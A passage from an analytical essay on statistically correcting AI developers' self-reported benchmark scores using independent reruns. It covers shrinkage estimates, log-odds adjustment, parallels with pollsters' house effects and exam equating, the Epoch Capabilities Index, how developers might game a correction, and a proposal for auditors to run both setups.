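On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the best estimate of τ² is zero. The five pairs that use Epoch AI's new setup have an average difference of 3.6 points, and the variance within OpenAI's and Anthropic's pairs is about 15. The company averages are no further apart than that variance would make them. Five pairs are too few to show that developers are alike on this test, but they give no reason to prefer a developer's own average to the common one.

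### Weighting a developer's own anchors

There are two ways to estimate a developer's usual offset. One is to use μ, which misses by the developer effect and so has an average squared error of τ². The other is to average the developer's n anchors, which leaves an average squared error of (ω² + σ²)/n. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error. The weight on the developer's own average is then

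B = [n/(ω² + σ²)] / [1/τ² + n/(ω² + σ²)] = τ² / [τ² + (ω² + σ²)/n]

and the estimated offset is

estimated offset = μ + B × (average d − μ)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate based on a few anchors towards the average of all developers. B is close to zero when the developer has few anchors or its offsets vary a lot, and it approaches one as the number of anchors grows.

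The forecast for an unchecked model has two sources of uncertainty. The estimate of the developer's usual offset may be wrong, with a variance of B(ω² + σ²)/n. The new model also brings its own drift and sampling error. If the parts follow bell curves, the 95% prediction interval for its rerun score is

reported score − estimated offset ± 1.96 × √[B(ω² + σ²)/n + ω² + σ²]

Only the first term under the root contains n, so adding anchors can reduce that term to almost nothing. But the new model's own drift remains, however many older models an outsider has tested.

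### When subtracting beats doing nothing

Many analysts would skip the shrinkage and subtract the developer's raw average. Over many developers, the expected squared misses are:

no correction: μ² + τ² + ω² + σ²

raw average: ω² + σ² + (ω² + σ²)/n

Leaving the score alone misses by the whole offset. Subtracting the raw average removes μ and the developer effect but adds the errors in the anchors. The terms ω² + σ² appear on both lines and cancel, so the raw correction helps when

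(ω² + σ²)/n < μ² + τ²

The earlier calculation for single developers was the same comparison, with the developer's usual offset held fixed. This version suits an analyst who must choose a policy before knowing which developer's score they will be adjusting.

With the Vals AI estimates, the right side is 1.5² + 2.0, or about 4.3, so one anchor is enough. If drift and sampling error together were as large as in Anthropic's full series against Epoch AI, the raw correction would need three anchors. On SWE-bench Verified it would need two, but subtracting the common 3.6 points would be better if τ² is close to zero.

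### One, three and ten anchors

Suppose a company reports 90% on GPQA Diamond for a model that nobody has rerun, and the company's earlier offsets average 4 points. The other inputs are assumptions: μ = 1.5, τ² = 2, ω² = 1 and σ² = 1. The values of μ and τ² follow the Vals AI estimates. The data give only the sum of ω² and σ², so the even split is a guess.

With three anchors, the calculation runs as follows:

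B = 2 / (2 + 2/3) = 0.75

estimated offset = 1.5 + 0.75 × (4 − 1.5) = 3.4

corrected score = 90 − 3.4 = 86.6

variance of the forecast = 0.75 × 2/3 + 1 + 1 = 2.5

interval = 86.6 ± 1.96 × √2.5 = 83.5 to 89.7

| Anchors | B | Estimated offset | Standard error of usual offset | Corrected score | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 88.5 | 84.6 to 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 87.3 | 83.9 to 90.6 |
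| 3 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 86.6 | 83.5 to 89.7 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 86.2 | 83.3 to 89.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 4.0 | 0 | 86.0 | 83.2 to 88.8 |

Using ten anchors instead of one cuts the uncertainty about the company's usual offset by more than half, but it narrows the prediction interval only from ±3.4 points to ±2.9. Even with unlimited anchors, the interval would be ±2.8. Averaging many more runs on both sides as well would remove the sampling error and narrow the interval to ±2.0, which is due to drift alone.

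Shrinkage helps most when there are few anchors. Under these assumptions, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 2.5 points with no correction. With one anchor, it is 2.0 points using the raw average and 1.7 using the shrunken one. With ten anchors, both give 1.5. Shrinkage would also have reduced the failed correction to Claude Opus 4.1's score, subtracting 5.8 points instead of 10.

The intervals are too narrow for real use because they treat μ and the three variances as known. They also assume normal distributions, which make large deviations very rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's observed 10-point offset is more than four standard deviations from the average under the assumed variances.

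The formula also treats drift as scatter around a fixed level, but Anthropic's offsets against Epoch AI seem to slide over time. If each offset is the previous one plus a random step, older anchors become less useful for predicting the next offset. The forecast should then rely mostly on the latest one or two anchors, and a developer with twenty anchors is hardly easier to predict than one with five.

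### Scores near 0% and 100%

Subtracting the same number of points from every score gives absurd results at the ends of the scale. If a company reports 2%, taking off 3.4 points leaves a negative score. If it reports 99%, the same subtraction more than quadruples the share of wrong answers, from 1% to 4.4%.

The usual remedy is to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

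log-odds(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The correction from the three-anchor example, from 90% to 86.6%, is then

δ = ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.866/0.134) ≈ 0.33

To correct another score, one converts it to log-odds, subtracts 0.33 and converts back. The table below ignores guessing.

| Reported score | After subtracting 3.4 points | After subtracting 0.33 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| 90 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
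| 50 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 1.4 |

The log-odds version keeps the adjusted score between 0% and 100%. However, it takes more than eight points off a score of 50%, so an offset measured on strong models becomes a very large correction for middling ones. This assumes that developers' setups raise middling scores more than high ones, which may not be true.

Across the seven predictions against Vals AI, averaging each company's earlier offsets in log-odds gives an average miss of 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the correction in points and 1.8 for no correction. The two corrections differ most on the Claude models. Switching from points to log-odds cuts the miss on Opus 4.6 from 2.9 points to 0.8, but raises it on Opus 4.7 from 0.9 to 2.6. Seven predictions are too few to choose a scale by accuracy, so the main argument for log-odds is that it avoids impossible scores.

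Multiple-choice tests need an extra step, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest achievable score counts as 100%. It adjusted for errors in the old edition of FrontierMath, which affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 40% of those in Tier 4. If about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, as one estimate suggests, the highest achievable score would be 92%. Several models already score above that, so the error adjustment would put them over 100%.

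A perfect score also has infinite log-odds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a simple fix, which is to clip scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting.

### Developer, benchmark or pair

The model so far covers one benchmark at a time. If a developer has no anchors on a benchmark, an analyst might correct its score there using the developer's offset from another benchmark. This works only if the offset depends mainly on the developer.

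CAISI's reruns suggest that the benchmark matters more. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking on both GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, which gives a small square of offsets:

| Developer | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −0.3 | +7.0 | +3.4 |
| Moonshot AI | +0.7 | +15.1 | +7.9 |
| Average | +0.2 | +11.1 | +5.6 |

If the effects of developer and benchmark were additive, DeepSeek's offset on GPQA Diamond would be 3.4 + 0.2 − 5.6, or about −2 points. It is actually −0.3, and the other three offsets also differ from their sums by about 1.8 points. The benchmark accounts for 78% of the variation among the four offsets, the developer for 14% and the particular pairing for 8%. With only one model per developer, drift or chance could account for all of the pairing's share and much of the developer's.

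OpenAI's record also varies by benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claimed 48.9% for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, while the researcher Alejandro Cuadron measured 30%. That 18.9-point offset is far larger than any of OpenAI's offsets on GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in Cuadron's test with 53%, and The Decoder notes that this model may have been used to develop the test procedure. If so, part of o1's offset comes from an outside setup that suited a competitor's model.

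A fuller model therefore starts from an average for each benchmark and evaluator, then adds a developer effect and a pair effect:

offset = average for benchmark and evaluator + developer effect + pair effect + drift + sampling error

An analyst can shrink each effect in the same way as before, but there are too few data for this to help much. SPAR's collection has 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks, so with 13 developers there would be about one pair for each combination of developer and benchmark. The effects for most combinations would shrink almost to zero, and the adjustment would come almost entirely from the benchmark's average.

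### Pollsters' house effects

Election forecasters have a similar problem. Polling companies differ in their interview methods, question wording and weighting, so one company's polls may all lean towards the same party. Forecasters call this lean a house effect.

Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), estimated house effects in the 2004 Australian federal election from 66 polls by five organisations. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in the published figures. The core of the model resembles the one for benchmark offsets:

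expected poll result = true support on that day + house effect of the pollster

True support changes from day to day, while each polling company's bias, or house effect, stays fixed. An online poll understated support for the governing Coalition by 5.7 points on average, while the polling company Galaxy was off by only 0.1. Jackman suggested using such estimates to correct the same companies' polls at the next election. Benchmark calibration similarly uses estimates from an old model to correct the score of a new one.

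The method depends on knowing the election result. Jackman forced the estimated support to end at the official figure, 52.74%, because otherwise the model could not separate voters' real support from the pollsters' biases. AI evaluation has no equivalent of that result. An independent rerun is more like a poll from another company, so comparing it with the developer's score can't establish which of them is right.

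House effects also need to stay constant. Polling companies have commercial reasons to keep one procedure, and Jackman contacted all five to confirm that theirs had not changed during the campaign. AI developers often change their procedures between releases.

An adjustment can account for a known change of method. Free Range Stats' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) gives the polling company Reid Research an additional house effect for its 2017 polls, to estimate how far its house effect had moved from earlier years. An analyst could add a similar term for every benchmark score a developer reports after adopting a new scaffold, but would still need a few reruns from after the change to estimate it.

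Pollsters can also all go wrong together. *A Moving Target?*, an analysis of 794 campaign polls from the UK's 21 post-war general elections, attributes a substantial part of the variation in polling error to the election rather than to differences among polls within it. Past house effects can't predict an error that is new to one election. The nearest equivalent for benchmarks is an upgrade to an evaluator's setup, such as Epoch AI's for SWE-bench Verified, which can shift every developer's offset at once.

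### Linking two exams

Testing companies link two exams using scores from a single group of people who took both. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, calls this a single-group design. Scores from anchor models run on a benchmark under two setups link those setups in the same way.

The best-known case is the conversion between the two main US college admission exams, the SAT and the ACT. The current tables are based on the scores of nearly 600,000 students in the class of 2017 who took both exams (ACT, 2018). With that many students, the estimated average relationship between the exams has almost no sampling error. An estimate based on a developer's three anchors on a benchmark has far more.

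Even so, College Board, which runs the SAT, warns that a converted score doesn't perfectly predict how a student would do on the other exam, and that the tables suit students who take both at about the same time. It also advises against converting averages. That advice applies to benchmarks too, because correcting a model's average over ten tests in log-odds gives a different result from correcting each score and then averaging.

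The link should also be the same for different groups of test-takers. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that it may differ between groups when the tests aren't interchangeable, and they propose measures of how much it differs. A testing company has enough students to check this directly.

A change in how students take a single exam is an even closer parallel. *An Investigation of Differential Mode Effects* (Wang and Steedle, 2020) compares the ACT on paper and on a computer. In earlier studies, students on computers scored slightly higher on average, especially in reading and English, and ACT adjusts for this. The adjustment could still be wrong for students who are less comfortable with computers.

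AI models vary in the same way, since a scaffold that helps one may do little for another from the same company. The next model may also belong to a new group. If an analyst estimates the offset between two setups from models that answer directly, then applies it to a model that reasons first, the estimate includes no models of that kind. ACT and College Board produced new conversion tables after the SAT's 2016 redesign, and benchmark offsets also need new anchors after a major change in the models or the setup.

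### Does the Epoch Capabilities Index correct for the tester?

The Epoch Capabilities Index mixes reported scores with independent ones, so a correction of this kind would suit it, but its documentation and the paper behind it show that it doesn't make one.

The paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The curve resembles the one CAISI uses, but it applies to whole benchmarks and adds a slope α for how sharply scores rise with capability. C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty:

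expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The equation has no term for who ran the test, so it treats Epoch AI's internal runs and external data alike. The paper does distinguish between them, noting that the internal runs use consistent setups while the external data generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. It also acknowledges that scores can depend heavily on the prompt, scaffold and computing effort.

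The current version keeps this equation and models uncertainty better. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which shrinks as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. Epoch AI fits the index using only the scores and makes no assumptions about the organisation behind a model. A benchmark with inconsistent setups may get a high noise level and so carry less weight, but the noise term can't remove a bias that always favours the same company.

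Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results and that relying on those alone could bias the index. Epoch AI therefore adds internal runs and independent leaderboards, which report results whatever they turn out to be. This reduces any bias in the index but doesn't correct individual scores.

Some of the bias cancels anyway. Fourteen of the benchmarks use developers' scores throughout. If every developer's score on one of them were too high by the same amount in log-odds, the benchmark would look easier, but the ranking of models would stay the same. Only differences between developers would distort the ranking. In the earlier model, μ cancels out of the index on these benchmarks, but the developer effect and drift do not.

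Overstating a score by δ in log-odds has the same effect on the index's equation as overstating the model's capability by δ/α, where α is the benchmark's slope. For the example's δ of 0.33, that is 1.6 index points on a steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and 4.1 on a shallow one such as WeirdML, a machine-learning test (slope 0.08). For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The real shift would be smaller, because a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to enter the index. Epoch AI also describes the developer-reported benchmarks as an older set, so newer models' index scores probably depend on them less.

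Adding a correction would be harder than it looks. One could insert a term h for each developer that applies only to its own reported scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−[α(C − D) + h]))

Estimating h cleanly would require both kinds of score on the same benchmark. The index's published list assigns each benchmark to a single source, so h would have to be estimated by comparing a company's results on one set of benchmarks with its results on another. A company's real strength on one set could then look like inflation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI ran SWE-bench Verified itself, so Anthropic's reporting can't explain the higher score there.

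### Could developers exploit a correction?

A published correction would give developers a reason to change their behaviour. No widely used correction seems to exist yet, so this argument is based on developers' incentives rather than their observed responses.

Suppose the company in the worked example has three anchors and adopts a more generous setup for its next model, which raises the reported score by 3 points. The correction uses only the old offsets, so the corrected score also rises by 3 points. If an outsider later reruns the model, its larger offset enters the company's average. With four anchors, B is 0.8 and each offset has a weight of 0.2, so the extra 3 points add only 0.6 points to the next correction.

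The correction also penalises a developer that becomes more careful. If the company switched to the evaluator's plain setup, its reported score would fall to about the rerun score, but the analyst would still subtract 3.4 points. The adjusted scores would be too low until enough new anchors had accumulated. Giving recent anchors more weight would speed up the adjustment but make the estimates noisier.

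A company could prepare for this by using a plain setup on models that outsiders are likely to rerun and a generous one on the rest. Evaluators concentrate on leading models and popular benchmarks, so the likely targets are easy to guess. The random reruns suggested earlier would make this tactic riskier.

Developers have a lot of freedom to choose a favourable setup. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how OpenAI presented GPT-4o in 2024. The model scored 88.7% on MMLU when it reasoned step by step, but the rival scores beside it came from runs without step-by-step reasoning. With the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed the difference, so a careful reader could have allowed for the extra 1.5 points.

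Reiter (2025), an account of leaderboard gaming, goes further on o1, accusing OpenAI of adjusting SWE-bench Verified to make the model look better, though it concedes that the changes might be justified. The gap of almost 19 points is real, but a difference between scaffolds can produce one nearly as large, as the 15-point gap for Kimi K2 Thinking shows.

An offset-based correction would miss some strategies for raising scores. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks. As with leaked answers, this raises both the reported score and the rerun score, and may leave the offset unchanged. A developer that knew the evaluator's prompt and tools could also train its model to do well with them, which would shrink the offset without improving the model for anyone else.

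### Running both setups

One proposal would replace much of this guesswork with measurement. Before releasing a model, a company would give an outside auditor access to it and choose which benchmarks to run. The auditor would run each one twice, once with the company's own tools and once with a standard setup, and publish both results at launch.

The two runs would split the offset into parts that ordinary reruns can't separate:

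offset = (reported score − audited score with company setup) + (audited score with company setup − audited score with standard setup)

Suppose the company reports 90%, and the auditor gets 88% with the company's setup and 84% with the standard one. The setup accounts for 4 points of the 6-point offset, and a customer who uses the company's tools may well benefit from them. The auditor couldn't reproduce the other 2 points, which might come from luck, selective reporting or an undisclosed difference in the model.

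Because the auditor measures the setup's effect on the model in question, they don't need to forecast it from older models. This removes the error from drift and leaves only sampling error. For a model like GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond, 16 runs with each setup would measure the difference to within about one point, compared with a prediction interval of ±2.9 points with ten anchors.

ARC Prize already does part of this with its two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra, as does Epoch AI with its SWE-bench Verified runs using Claude Code and Codex. Neither has a commitment from every company to submit its models before release.

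The auditor would need enough time with the model and some assurance that it was testing the version the company meant to sell. Running agentic tests twice would be expensive. A company might submit only the benchmarks on which it expected to do well, so the auditor would have to require the same core set from every company. Auditors who depended on one company for funding would have a reason to please it, so the proposal would spread the cost among companies, governments and donors, and keep the companies off the auditors' boards.

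Outside scores need as much documentation as developers' own. Türkoğlu argues that third-party evaluations in technical reports are evidence the developer didn't produce, but still require a description of what the tester measured. For an audit, that would mean publishing the prompts, limits and number of runs for both setups.

The standard setup would also have to change as models improve. Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars independently since 1997, has revised its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. An AI auditor could go further and rerun a few older models on each new version of the setup, to show readers how much of a change in scores came from the revision.
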